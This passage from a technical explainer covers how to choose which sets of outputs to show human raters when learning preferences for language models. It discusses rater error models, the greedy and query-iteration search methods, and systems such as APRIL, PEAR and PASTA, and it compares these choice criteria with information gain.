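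| {x1, x4} | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| {x3, x4} | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.502 | 0.570 |

When raters make no errors or moderate ones, {x1, x4} is both the best pair to offer and the best question to ask. At γ = 1, the best pair to offer is {x1, x2}, with an EUS of 0.555, but the best question is {x3, x4}, with an EPU of 0.570.

The reason is the same one that made step 3 fail. The outputs x3 and x4 are extremes, so raters can tell them apart a little more easily. They err on 39% of picks from {x3, x4} and on 44% of picks from {x1, x2}. The system recommends x1 after a rater picks x3, and x2 after a rater picks x4. T turns the best question, {x3, x4}, into the best offer, {x1, x2}, but raters do worse when they choose between x1 and x2 themselves than when the system assigns them one based on their answer to the easier question.

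The difference between 0.570 and 0.555 is far below the bound of 0.2785. But the best question improves on the 0.55 available without asking by only 0.020, and {x1, x2} by only 0.005, so a system that asked about the best set to offer would lose three quarters of the value of asking. The bound allows this because it guarantees only 0.570 − 0.2785, or about 0.29, which is much less than the 0.55 available without asking. At γ = 10 the bound is 0.028 and the best question is worth 0.112, so the bound does guarantee part of the value of asking.

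Raters at γ = 1 are very noisy in this example and would pick a worthless output over a perfect one 27% of the time. But the error rate depends on γ multiplied by the gap in value between outputs, so careful raters could cause the same problem late in a session, when the remaining outputs are similar in value.

Errors can make a particular question more informative. Suppose every rater prefers one output to another, some slightly and others strongly. Error-free raters would all give the same answer, so the system would learn nothing. Logistic raters pick the worse output mostly when their preference is slight, so the system can learn from their mistakes how strong their preferences are. But Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best question for logistic raters is still worth no more than the best question for error-free ones.

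### Why a larger set can be worse

Adding an output that no rater prefers cannot lower EUS if raters never err. If they do err, it can, under the logistic model as well as under constant error. Suppose a rater's favourite is worth 3/γ more than every other output in the set. The expected loss is 0.14/γ if the favourite appears with one other output, 0.50/γ with four and 0.93/γ with nine. The loss grows because each extra output makes a mistaken pick slightly more likely.

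Adding an output can also help, because it may be the favourite of a type of rater whom the set didn't yet serve. This benefit tends to shrink as the set grows, so the errors can eventually outweigh it. Viappiani and Boutilier found that this happened in simulations with the rental database. After five answers from each simulated user, a greedy method built sets by repeatedly adding the rental that gave the highest EUS. With logistic errors, EUS peaked at eight rentals and then slowly declined. Sets from the other methods stopped improving noticeably at about ten to twelve rentals. Showing the user a random pair was worse, on average, than giving them the best single recommendation.

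A falling EUS matters most when users keep what they pick. A paid rater doesn't keep the output, and the system need not recommend something the rater chose by mistake. In the example with A, B and Z, adding Z lowered EUS by one point but EPU by only half a point. Since EPU still fell, a larger set isn't automatically a better question either.

### Choosing the set as if raters never erred

One way to simplify the choice of a set is to ignore rater errors at that stage. Astudillo and colleagues do this with a rule called qEUBO, which chooses the set with the highest error-free EUS. The system still allows for errors when it updates its belief after an answer.

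For logistic raters, the set S that qEUBO chooses satisfies

EPU(S) ≥ EPU of the best question for error-free raters − (1/γ) L((k − 1)/e).

The proof starts from the equivalence theorem, by which the error-free EUS of S equals the EPU of the best error-free question. Errors reduce the EUS of S by at most Δ_k, and the EPU of S with errors is at least as high as its EUS with errors. The EPU of S with errors is therefore at most Δ_k below that of the best error-free question. No question to logistic raters has a higher EPU than the best question to error-free raters, so S is also within Δ_k of the best question to logistic raters.

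In the five-output example, qEUBO chooses {x1, x4} at every noise level. At γ = 1 that question has a value of 0.010, half that of the best question but twice that of {x1, x2}, the pair that maximises EUS with errors included. So accounting for errors doesn't guarantee a better question if the system maximises the wrong quantity.

Simulations also suggest that ignoring errors does little harm in many cases. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users who made errors, ran their greedy method as if the users never erred, and report no advantage from accounting for the errors. With sets of three rentals, the method found the best rental after about five questions at γ = 20 and about twelve at γ = 5. However, in a few runs with pairs from a database of Boston houses at γ = 5, it got stuck on an inferior house. Astudillo and colleagues tested three problems with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on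 pairs of near-best options. Their rule had its clearest lead over its competitors at 10% and was still ahead at 30%. In separate tests, it needed fewer questions with sets of four than with pairs.

### Convergence and a rule that gets stuck

The proof by Astudillo and colleagues that qEUBO eventually finds the best output, using pairs from a finite pool, needs three further conditions:

1. No two outputs have exactly the same utility.
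2. The rater picks the better output in any pair with a probability of at least some fixed a > 1/2.
3. The expected gain from replacing one output with another, counting losses as zero, stays within fixed multiples of the probability that the replacement is better.

These conditions hold for logistic raters if the gap in utility between any two outputs lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. They also hold for raters with constant error if the belief about utilities is a non-degenerate Gaussian process, under which the utilities of any group of outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The paper's experiments combine a Gaussian process with logistic errors. Neither case covers this combination, because a Gaussian process allows arbitrarily small gaps, which make a logistic rater's answers arbitrarily close to random.

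The proof is based on the entropy, or uncertainty, of the system's belief about how the rater would rank the pool. Each question reduces the expected entropy by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the current recommendation is wrong. The entropy starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so those probabilities have a finite sum over all questions. The expected gap in utility between the best output and the recommended one is at most a constant times the probability that the recommendation is wrong, so these gaps have a finite sum too. Since the expected gap never grows as answers accumulate, it must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions asked.

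The inequalities in the proof give only a very loose upper limit on the number of wasted questions. Suppose there are ten outputs, all rankings are equally likely at first, raters are right at least 80% of the time, and the upper multiple in the third condition is ten times the lower one. The limit on the expected number of rounds with a wrong recommendation is then about 3,500, though the real number is probably far smaller.

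Convergence is still worth proving, because a plausible rule can fail to converge. Expected improvement is a popular rule in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where the system can measure the value of each option directly. Its adaptation to comparisons scores a new set by how far the utility of the set's best member is expected to exceed the highest expected utility among the outputs already shown, counting any shortfall as zero.

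Astudillo and colleagues construct a case with four outputs. The current answer has a known utility of 0, and another has a known utility of −1. Two new answers are either both better than the current one, with utilities of 1 and 0.5, or both worse, with utilities of −0.5 and −1. The system doesn't know which new answer ranks higher. If the probability that both new answers are better is 0.3, the relevant pairs score as follows.

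| Pair | Expected improvement | qEUBO |
|---|---|---|
| Both new answers | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| The current answer and one new answer | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Expected improvement chooses the two new answers. The rater's pick indicates which of them is better, but not whether either beats the current answer. The probability that they do stays at 0.3, so the system shows raters the same pair forever and keeps recommending the current answer, at an expected loss of 0.3. The rule qEUBO includes the current answer in the comparison because its score includes the loss when both new answers are bad.

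A system that can only compare options needs a well-understood one as a reference point, although it would gain nothing by measuring that option again if it could measure values directly. The problem also occurred outside the artificial case, in a simulation that began with many comparisons against one good, well-understood option. Expected improvement stalled, while qEUBO kept improving.

### Calculating the value of a noisy answer exactly

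Ignoring errors was partly a matter of convenience. With a Gaussian-process belief, the exact EPU of a noisy answer seemed too hard to compute. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found a formula for pairs. They assume probit errors, which resemble logistic ones but follow the normal distribution. A rater then picks x1 over x2 exactly when

D + ε ≥ 0, where D = u(x1) − u(x2)

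and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². This turns a noisy pick into a simple inequality between normal variables. If m(y) is the expected utility of an output y before the question, its expected utility after a pick of x1 is

m(y) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov(u(y), D) / √(Var(D) + σ²), with τ = E(D) / √(Var(D) + σ²).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The estimate rises for outputs that raters tend to like when they prefer x1 to x2, and the noise σ² makes the change smaller. Substituting these values into the definition of EPU gives the question's exact value.

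The exact rule often outperformed existing rules on benchmark problems, though Wu and Gardner also present a case where it does poorly. The formula covers only pairs, and the belief it uses is approximate, because a Gaussian process is no longer exactly Gaussian after updating on noisy picks.

The error-free score can also exceed the exact value of a noisy question, although Wu and Gardner describe it as a lower bound. In the five-output example, {x1, x4} has an error-free EUS of 0.674, but its EPU at γ = 1 is only 0.560. As answers approach pure noise, the EPU of any question falls to the value of not asking, while the qEUBO score stays the same. The score can therefore greatly overstate what an answer is worth even when it ranks sets reasonably well, so a system deciding whether another judgement is worth collecting should estimate the EPU with errors included.

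## Selecting a set from a large pool of AI outputs

A language model can write 100 answers to a single prompt, and those answers make 3,921,225 different sets of four. Scoring one set is quick, but a system can't score millions of them while a rater waits. It needs a way to find a good set after scoring only a few hundred.

### The cost of checking every set

Suppose the pool contains n outputs, the rater will see k of them, and the system represents its belief by l sampled utility functions, each standing for a possible rater. Computing the EPU of one set takes about n × k × l steps, because it requires searching the whole pool after each possible pick. Computing the set's EUS takes only about k × l steps. When raters choose without error, the system can maximise EUS instead, by the equivalence theorem, which reduces the number of steps in an exhaustive search by a factor of n.

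Viappiani and Boutilier give the growth rates in the table below. The last column applies them to 100 outputs, 1,000 sampled utility functions and sets of four, counting each possible set once.

| Method | Growth of running time | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search by EPU | n^(k+1) × k × l | 1.6 trillion |
| Exhaustive search by EUS | n^k × k × l | 16 billion |
| Greedy search by EUS | n × k² × l | 1.6 million |
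| Query iteration, per round | n × k × l | 400,000 |

Price and Messinger showed that finding the set with the highest EUS is NP-complete when k can grow, so no known exact method stays fast for large sets. In practice k is small, because people can compare only a few outputs at once. The pool does grow, but the last two methods in the table scale linearly with its size.

### Adding one output at a time

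The greedy method starts with the output that has the highest expected utility. It then repeatedly adds the output that raises EUS the most, until the set has k members. Choosing four outputs out of 100 takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 evaluations.

The quality of the result depends on a property called submodularity. A function f of sets is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and x is in neither,

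f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

An output therefore adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it. Error-free EUS has this property. For a rater with parameters w, adding x to A is worth

max{0, u(x; w) − max_{y in A} u(y; w)}.

As the set grows, its best utility never falls, so the gain from adding a given output can only shrink or stay the same. This also holds for the gain averaged over raters. In Boutilier's ring, diminishing returns failed between successive questions, not between the outputs in one set.

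Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher worked out in 1978 how far a greedy search can fall short for such functions. Let S be the set so far and S\* the best set of k outputs. Adding all of S\* to S would raise EUS at least to EUS(S\*). By submodularity, the gains from adding the k members separately sum to at least as much, so one of them alone must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The greedy method picks an output at least that good. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, and the greedy set achieves at least

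1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the highest EUS. That is 75% for pairs, 70% for sets of three, 68% for sets of four and never less than 63%. The same percentages hold for EPU, because the best set has the same value for both purposes and a set's EPU is never below its EUS.

These percentages assume that utilities are never negative, and they depend on where the scale's zero is, but reward-model scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would not change any rater's choice, but it would make almost any set look 99% optimal. We can get a more useful guarantee by applying the same argument after the first step, when the set contains only the best single recommendation. The remaining gap is the EVOI of the best question, and k − 1 further steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) of it. A greedy pair therefore has at least half the EVOI of the best pair, wherever the zero is.

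In the example of four answers that trade brevity against detail, the greedy method begins with one of the two compromises, x2 or x3, each of which has an expected utility of 0.55. If it begins with x2, the best addition is x4, and the pair has an EUS of 0.8. The best pair is the two extremes, x1 and x4, with an EUS of 1.0. The greedy method misses this pair because it never removes an output, so it keeps a compromise that was the best choice only when the set had one member.

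Rater errors weaken the guarantees. Under constant error, EUS is still submodular, but adding an output can lower it. Viappiani and Boutilier then rely on a randomised greedy method that achieves at least 1/e of the optimum, or 37%, on average. Under logistic errors EUS is no longer submodular, so they run the greedy method on error-free EUS and allow for the largest loss that errors can cause. The resulting set achieves at least

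1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k − Δ_k / EUS\*

of the best possible value with errors, where EUS\* is the highest error-free EUS. In the five-output example, where EUS\* is 0.674, this guarantees 71% at γ = 10 but only 34% at γ = 1. The greedy pair there is {x1, x2}. At γ = 1 it actually reaches 97% of the best EPU, although this is the pair that loses three quarters of the value of asking.

### Skipping evaluations

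Submodularity also reduces computation. An output's gain never increases as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. Lazy evaluation, which Viappiani and Boutilier take from Minoux, sorts the outputs by their last calculated gains. In each round, the system recalculates gains from the top of the list and stops when the best new gain is larger than the next stored one, since no output further down can beat it.

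The five-output example shows when this helps. The greedy method begins with x2. In the second round, the stored gains are the expected utilities, all at least 0.375, while the best new gain is 0.112, from x1. The system therefore has to evaluate every output. After it adds x1, the stored gains are 0.104 for x3, 0.017 for x4 and 0.010 for x5. It recalculates the gain for x3, which drops to 0.006 because x1 already suits most of the raters who would have liked x3. It then recalculates the gain for x4, which is still 0.017. Since this exceeds x5's stored gain, the system can add x4 without recalculating x5. Viappiani and Boutilier note that a round often needs very few evaluations in a large pool. But the second round, which is the last when choosing a pair, may require evaluating nearly every output, as it does here.

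### Improving a whole set at once

Query iteration searches for a set by repeatedly applying the operator T from the equivalence proof until EUS stops rising. T replaces each output in a set with the best recommendation after a rater picks that output. This corrects the greedy result above in one step. If a rater picks x2 from {x2, x4}, the system would recommend x1, so T turns the set into {x1, x4}, the optimum. In the five-output example, a search starting from {x1, x3} moves to {x2, x3} and then to {x1, x4}, where it stops.

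The method can also stop at a single output, which gives raters nothing to choose between and so has an EVOI of zero. This happens when the same output would be the best recommendation after every pick. T then shrinks the set to that output, and applying T again changes nothing. In the ring of six specialised answers, for example, a search that starts from {A1, A4} ends with the safe answer alone. This is also the worst case for quality, but if utilities are never negative, any set at which query iteration stops has at least 1/k of the highest EUS, or half for pairs.

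If the search starts from a set whose EUS is higher than the expected utility of the best single output, it can't fall back to one output, because T never lowers EUS when raters make no errors. Viappiani and Boutilier use a "sampling" start. They take the best single recommendation and draw utility functions from the belief. For each function, they add the output with the highest utility if it beats every output already in the set. The search can also start from the greedy set, whose EUS T can raise but not lower.

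Their timings, in seconds, show how much the shortcuts save.

| Pool | Set size | Exhaustive EUS | Greedy, lazy | Query iteration, sampling start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 synthetic items | 2 | 1.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 81 synthetic items | 3 | 36.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 81 synthetic items | 5 | 289.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 187 rentals | 2 | 2.55 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 187 rentals | 3 | 97.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
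| 187 rentals | 7 | – | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 506 Boston houses | 2 | 41.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 506 Boston houses | 7 | – | 0.13 | 0.03 |

In simulations with error-free users and pairs of rentals, the greedy method found good recommendations almost as quickly as exhaustive search, and query iteration was somewhat slower. With noisy users and the Boston houses, the greedy method occasionally got stuck, but query iteration did well.

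The times in the table don't include maintaining the belief. Each update took less than a second, but every four to eight answers the system had to draw new utility functions to replace those that the answers had made implausible. With 50,000 functions, this took 30 to 60 seconds. For pools of a few hundred outputs, maintaining the belief is now slower than searching for a set.

### Searching with gradients

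Query iteration still goes through the whole pool in every round. Vendrov and colleagues wanted to choose questions from catalogues of up to a million items, so they let the search leave the catalogue. They treat an output as a point in feature space that need not correspond to anything real. With linear utilities and logistic errors, they look for k points x_1, …, x_k to ask about and k points y_1, …, y_k to recommend that together maximise

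(1/l) Σ_j Σ_i (w_j · y_i) P(x_i | S, w_j),

where S is the set of points to ask about and w_1, …, w_l are weights sampled from the belief. If each y_i is the best recommendation after a pick of x_i, this is the EPU of the question. The expression changes smoothly as the points move, so the system can improve them by gradient ascent, using the same software that trains neural networks. A faster version makes each y_i equal to x_i, which the equivalence theorem justifies approximately.

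The system must then replace these imaginary outputs with real ones. Choosing the real output nearest to each imaginary one can make the question uninformative, for example if the two nearest outputs differ only in a feature that reveals nothing useful. Vendrov and colleagues instead apply T once, which replaces each imaginary output with the real output that would be best to recommend if the rater picked the imaginary one.

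The greedy method took 17.6 seconds to choose a set of five from a million books, using 500 sampled utility functions, while the fastest gradient method took 1.0 second. With only 1,682 films, greedy was faster, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 0.95 for the gradient method. The methods also differed in the quality of their questions. For pairs from 5,000 artificial items, the best possible first question had an EVOI of 3.36. Query iteration reached 3.33, one of the gradient methods 3.27 and greedy 3.08. For a pool of 200,000 books, the gradient methods reached only about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods, and their results depended heavily on the starting point.

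Gradient search is therefore more useful for a large catalogue than for generated text. The greedy method can choose from a few hundred generated answers in a fraction of a second. Gradient search would still need a pool of generated answers, because the points it finds in feature space have no text and must be matched to real answers.

### A procedure for language-model outputs

For a language model, the parts fit together as follows.

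1. Sample a pool of outputs for the prompt, perhaps 50 to 200. Vary the instructions or the randomness of the sampling so that the outputs differ in more than wording.
2. Represent the uncertainty about the rater's utility function with an ensemble, a Bayesian last layer or a Gaussian process.
3. Draw l utility functions from this belief and score every output with each of them. The result is a table with a row for each possible rater and a column for each output. At first all rows have equal weight.
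4. Build the set greedily. Start with the column that has the highest average, and note the best score so far in each row. Then add the column that most increases the average of those best scores, until the set has k members.
5. Estimate the EPU of this set with rater errors included. If it exceeds the value of the current best recommendation by less than a judgement is worth, stop asking.
6. Show the rater the set and record which output they pick.
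7. Multiply the weight of each row by the probability that the choice model gives to that pick, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. When a few rows hold most of the weight, draw new ones from the updated belief. Then return to step 4, or to step 1 with a new prompt.

An ensemble is the simplest choice in step 2. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points or on different parts of the data, and each model provides one row. But ten models provide only ten rows, and after a few answers one or two rows will hold nearly all the weight, so the developers must retrain.

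A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model's features fixed and puts a probability distribution, usually a normal one, over the final weights. The system can then draw any number of rows. Viappiani and Boutilier suggest this approach for neural networks. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* similarly uses a network, trained to predict film ratings, that gives each user a normal distribution over weights. However, only the weights are uncertain, so if the features don't capture something that raters care about, no row will reflect it.

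A Gaussian process puts the distribution directly on the utilities and uses a measure of similarity between outputs to generalise from one output to another. It doesn't assume that utility is linear in the features. However, exact calculations become slow as judgements accumulate, and the results depend on how well the similarity measure matches what raters notice.

Software already exists for scoring a set in this way. BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, draws joint utilities for the members of a set, takes the largest in each draw and averages the results. This is error-free EUS, which the library calls qEUBO after the rule of Astudillo and colleagues. For two outputs x and y whose utilities are jointly normal, the library uses an exact formula:

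EUS({x, y}) = m(y) + d Φ(d/s) + s φ(d/s),

where m is expected utility, d = m(x) − m(y), and s² is the variance of u(x) − u(y). As before, φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. What matters is the uncertainty about the difference between the two outputs, and not the uncertainty about each one. That is why step 3 scores all outputs with the same utility function. If the system drew each score separately, it would treat two almost identical answers as if one might be far better than the other, and would overvalue showing them together.

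### Where the procedure can fail

The search can only choose from what the language model wrote. Suppose the pool in the brevity-and-detail example contained only the two compromises, x2 and x3. The best pair would then have an EUS and an EPU of 0.6, whereas the full pool of four allowed an EPU of 1.0. The EPU would be lower because the pool would contain nothing better to recommend once the rater's type was known. Adding a hundred similar compromises would barely help. A language model tuned to please the average rater may well write pools of this kind, so variety in step 1 can matter more than the choice of search method.

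Ensembles can fail because their members make the same mistakes. Suppose all the reward models learned from raters who mostly wanted detail, and half the models put a weight of 0.2 on brevity and the other half 0.3. The models give different scores, but they all rank x1, the most detailed answer, first. Every question then has an EVOI of zero, and the system recommends x1 without asking, even if half of its new raters want brevity. Training more models on the same data would probably not reveal the problem, because they would make the same mistake.

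Uncertainty estimates can also be too narrow overall. Suppose the current best output leads another by 0.5 in expected utility, and the standard deviation s of the difference should be 1. Showing the second output alongside the first then raises EUS by 0.198, according to the formula for pairs. If the system instead sets s to 0.25, it calculates a gain of only 0.002, more than ninety times too small. It may then stop asking questions too early, or use them on outputs with high average scores when others have a better chance of changing the recommendation.

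Developers can check for this by holding back some judgements and comparing them with the system's predictions. When the system gives an output a 90% chance of being picked, raters should pick it about 90% of the time. If they pick it much less often, the belief is too narrow or raters make more errors than the choice model assumes. This check works only for the kinds of outputs and raters in the held-back data, so it could miss the shared preference for detail if those raters wanted detail too.

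### Systems that have chosen sets of generated outputs

An early system to apply EUS to behaviour that a machine generates was APRIL. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, designed it for robot swarms, where an expert may recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or define a reward. In each round the agent carries out a new trajectory, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. One member of each pair is therefore fixed, and the system only has to search for the other. It describes a trajectory by the share of time the agent spends in each of its sensor and motor states, and scores the trajectory by the average of

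max{w · new trajectory, w · best so far}

over the weights w that are consistent with earlier answers. This is error-free EUS for a pair.

Computing that average exactly is impractical with many features, so Akrour and colleagues approximate it. They use a support vector machine (a standard method for learning from labelled examples) to fit one typical w for the case where the new trajectory wins and another for the case where it loses, then estimate the probability of each case from the quality of the fit. In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates, the approximation performed much like a direct estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weights, though it became less accurate as the number of features grew from 10 to 100. The approximation has none of the formal guarantees of exact EUS.

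In the main tests, the agent had to drive a simulated car up a hill or choose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, and a fixed rule was used in place of a human expert. After 15 comparisons, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, after about seven rounds for the car and two for the patient, but it needed an expert who could perform the task. These results show that a few comparisons can be enough, at least when the answers are perfectly consistent.

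PEAR is closer to the procedure for language models. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for people whom an automated system has turned down, for instance for a loan. It outputs plans, each a sequence of changes that would reverse the decision, such as getting a degree and then a better-paid job. The difficulty of each change for a particular person is unknown. PEAR generates candidate plans with a learned search method, builds a set by greedily maximising error-free EUS, asks the user which plan they prefer and updates its belief with Bayes' rule.

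De Toni and colleagues used EUS to choose sets of plans, but their users were simulated, each with randomly drawn costs. They tested sets of two and four plans on two public datasets, one about incomes and one about credit. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the plan PEAR would find given the user's costs and 1 is the plan it would propose without any answers from the user. After ten questions, regret on the income data ranged from about 0.09, for error-free users who saw four plans, to 0.40, for logistic users who saw two. On the credit data, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

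The size of PEAR's advantage depends on which method it is compared with. On the income data, the average cost of its plans to users was about half that of plans from an earlier version of its search method that ignored personal costs (142 to 147 units against 286). Another competitor's plans had a cost of 154, but that method found a successful plan for only 78% of users, while PEAR found one for almost all. The researchers acknowledge that the field still lacks tests with real users, which are hard to arrange because participants would have to feel that a decision had treated them unfairly.

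PEAR's pool may also limit what its users can choose. The system generates candidates using the average of its belief about the user's costs, so the pool may leave out plans that suit someone with unusual costs. Generating some candidates from individual draws of that belief could help, and prompts for a language model could be varied in the same way.

PASTA, Google's text-to-image agent, learned from human raters but did not use EUS. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) describes sessions in which a rater types a short prompt and then makes five choices. Before each choice, a model that handles text and images writes 25 versions of the prompt that add detail. PASTA selects four of them, and an image generator produces four images from each. The rater sees the 16 images in four columns and picks the column that contains the best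 image.

PASTA scores a set of four prompts by averaging their individual values. Each value is a learned prediction of how satisfied the rater will be at the end of the session, so it can include some benefit from learning about the rater during it. But an average ignores whether the columns would appeal to different people. In the brevity-and-detail example, averaging expected utilities would favour the two compromises, even though that pair has the lowest EUS. PASTA gets variety from a separate rule that a set can include at most one candidate from each of five categories, such as rephrasing or adding detail.

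Averaging makes the search easy because the system only has to sort the candidates. But the greedy method would need just 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 = 94 evaluations to choose four of 25 by EUS, so the search can't be the main obstacle. The system would also have to predict how much each type of rater will like a prompt's images before those images exist, which is harder.

Nabati and colleagues collected more than 7,000 five-turn sessions from about 100 paid raters and added over 30,000 simulated ones. For the tests with raters, they trained a single Gemini 1.5 Flash model to imitate PASTA and produce its sets directly. Raters who compared the final images preferred PASTA's to those of the untuned Gemini model, a relative improvement of 85%. With a different image generator and no further training, the improvement was 20%. Training on simulated sessions alone gave slightly worse results than no training,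 while training on real and simulated sessions together gave the best results. These results are good evidence that adapting sets to human picks improves the final image, but they didn't compare PASTA's averaging rule with EUS.

EUS remains in use for other kinds of output. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes the two-output version as commonly used and applies it to pairs of parameter settings. Its system can generate two new settings or, as in APRIL, compare one new setting with the best so far. The language-model procedure relies on a pool of generated texts that covers raters' tastes and a reward model whose uncertainty is accurate enough to guide the choice. These systems provide little evidence on either requirement because none of them chose among written answers.

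## Other criteria for choosing questions, and the goals they serve

The systems described so far ask questions to recommend a good output to the person who answers. Developers training a reward model instead collect judgements so that the model can score new outputs for thousands of other prompts. In this setting, an answer doesn't lead to a single recommendation, so EVOI is undefined until someone specifies the decision that the judgements should improve. Researchers who collect such data usually use other criteria, many of which measure how much an answer reveals about raters' tastes in general.

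### Making the decision "which policy to deploy"

One way to keep EVOI is to name a larger decision. A developer who has fitted a reward model will eventually deploy one policy, so the value of a belief P can be the best score that any policy achieves under it:

V(P) = max over policies of { average expected utility − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model) }.

The average covers the prompts that users will send. This is the ordinary RLHF objective with expected utility in place of the reward. If P_x is the belief after the rater picks x, then

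EVOI(S) = Σ_{x in S} P(x | S) V(P_x) − V(P).

This seems to require training a new policy for every possible answer, but Liu and colleagues give a formula for the best policy that avoids this. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output y, written ref(y), by exp(EU(y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

V(P) = average over prompts of τ log Σ_y ref(y) exp(EU(y)/τ).

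A developer can therefore sample outputs from the reference model for a few hundred prompts and recalculate only their expected utilities after each possible pick. The estimate becomes unreliable when τ is small, because a few rare outputs then dominate the sum.

In the earlier example of a short and a long medical answer, suppose the reference model gives each with equal probability, τ = 1, and all users are of the same type as the rater. The question then has an EVOI of 0.97, less than the 1.2 it had for a single recommendation, because the penalty keeps some probability on the worse answer. If the rater's pick gave no information about other prompts, and this prompt made up only one in a thousand, the EVOI would be about 0.001. Nearly all the value of a judgement to a reward model comes from what it implies about other prompts.

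EUS leaves this out, because it counts only the utility of the output that the rater picks. A set of answers that divides raters sharply can have a high EUS even if users almost never send the prompt. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply when raters compare outputs for one prompt, since the system can't put a policy into the set and doesn't deploy the output that the rater picked. It would still apply if raters compared whole policies, perhaps after using each one for a week. So for reward-model training, the developer has to calculate EPU over policies directly and can't use EUS as a shortcut.

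The formula for V(P) also shows what makes a question useful. If an answer changes the belief only slightly, then

EVOI(S) ≈ (1/2τ) × average over prompts and picks of Var(change in EU(y)),

where the variance is over the outputs y that the current best policy would produce. A question is valuable if its answer would change the relative scores of outputs that the policy is likely to produce, on any prompt. With many prompts, this comes close to measuring how much the system learns overall, except that outputs the policy would almost never produce count for almost nothing.

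### Measuring what an answer teaches

Mutual information, also called information gain, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. Let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Then

MI(S) = H(P(· | S)) − Σ_w P(w) H(P(· | S, w)).

Information gain is the unpredictability of the rater's pick minus the unpredictability that would remain if w were known. If raters choose without error, the second term is zero, so the best set is the one in which every output is equally likely to be picked. If a set consists of two identical outputs, the rater is equally likely to pick either one whatever w is, so the information gain is zero.

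Subtracting the rater's own noise steers the system away from pairs that raters can barely tell apart. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal, an older rule that chooses questions to eliminate as much of the belief as possible with each answer. In simulated driving and robot tasks, information gain learned faster in every case, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that if raters give numerical scores and the belief is a Gaussian process, maximizing information gain simplifies to choosing the question whose answer has the highest predicted variance.

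D-optimal design serves a similar purpose for a whole batch of questions. Suppose utility is linear in an output's features, and let z be the list of differences between the features of two outputs. Under the logistic model with γ = 1, a comparison of the two contributes

p(1 − p) z zᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here p is the probability that the rater picks the first output, and z zᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is z_i z_j. A comparison is therefore informative when the outputs differ a lot in their features but not much in utility. A D-optimal design chooses the batch that maximises the logarithm of the determinant of the summed matrix. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume. For a normal belief, it also minimises the entropy, so D-optimality and information gain usually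 favour similar questions.

### A question that settles something irrelevant

Suppose a chatbot has four possible answers to a prompt. Two are good, one concise and one detailed. The other two are poor, one rude and one off-topic. Raters choose without error, and the system is uncertain about two independent matters.

| Raters | Share | Concise | Detailed | Rude | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
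| Prefer concise, mind rudeness less | 40% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Prefer concise, mind irrelevance less | 40% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefer detailed, mind rudeness less | 10% | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Prefer detailed, mind irrelevance less | 10% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Without asking, the system would recommend the concise answer, which has an expected utility of 9.2. The six possible pairs then score as follows.

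| Pair | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| Concise and detailed | 0.72 bits | 0.8 |
| Rude and off-topic | 1 bit | 0 |
| Any good answer with any poor one | 0 bits | 0 |

Information gain selects the two poor answers, because raters' choice between them is the hardest to predict. But the system should never recommend either one, so learning which one raters prefer can't improve the recommendation. EVOI selects the two good answers. A rater who ranked all four would provide both comparisons, which is one reason to collect rankings.

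*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing questions by information gain may waste some of them on trying to pin down every parameter. Many parameter values can give the same reward, and many rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The paper's method measures information only about differences that matter for a stated purpose, such as how the reward ranks behaviours. It outperformed ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, in an assistive-robot task where the learned reward had to transfer to a new setting, and on a language task with real data. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* reports a similar result for larger sets. In a simulation with 10,000 items, sets of five and 20 questions per user, EVOI led to better recommendations than mutual information at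 every stage. That test measured recommendation quality, which EVOI is designed to improve.

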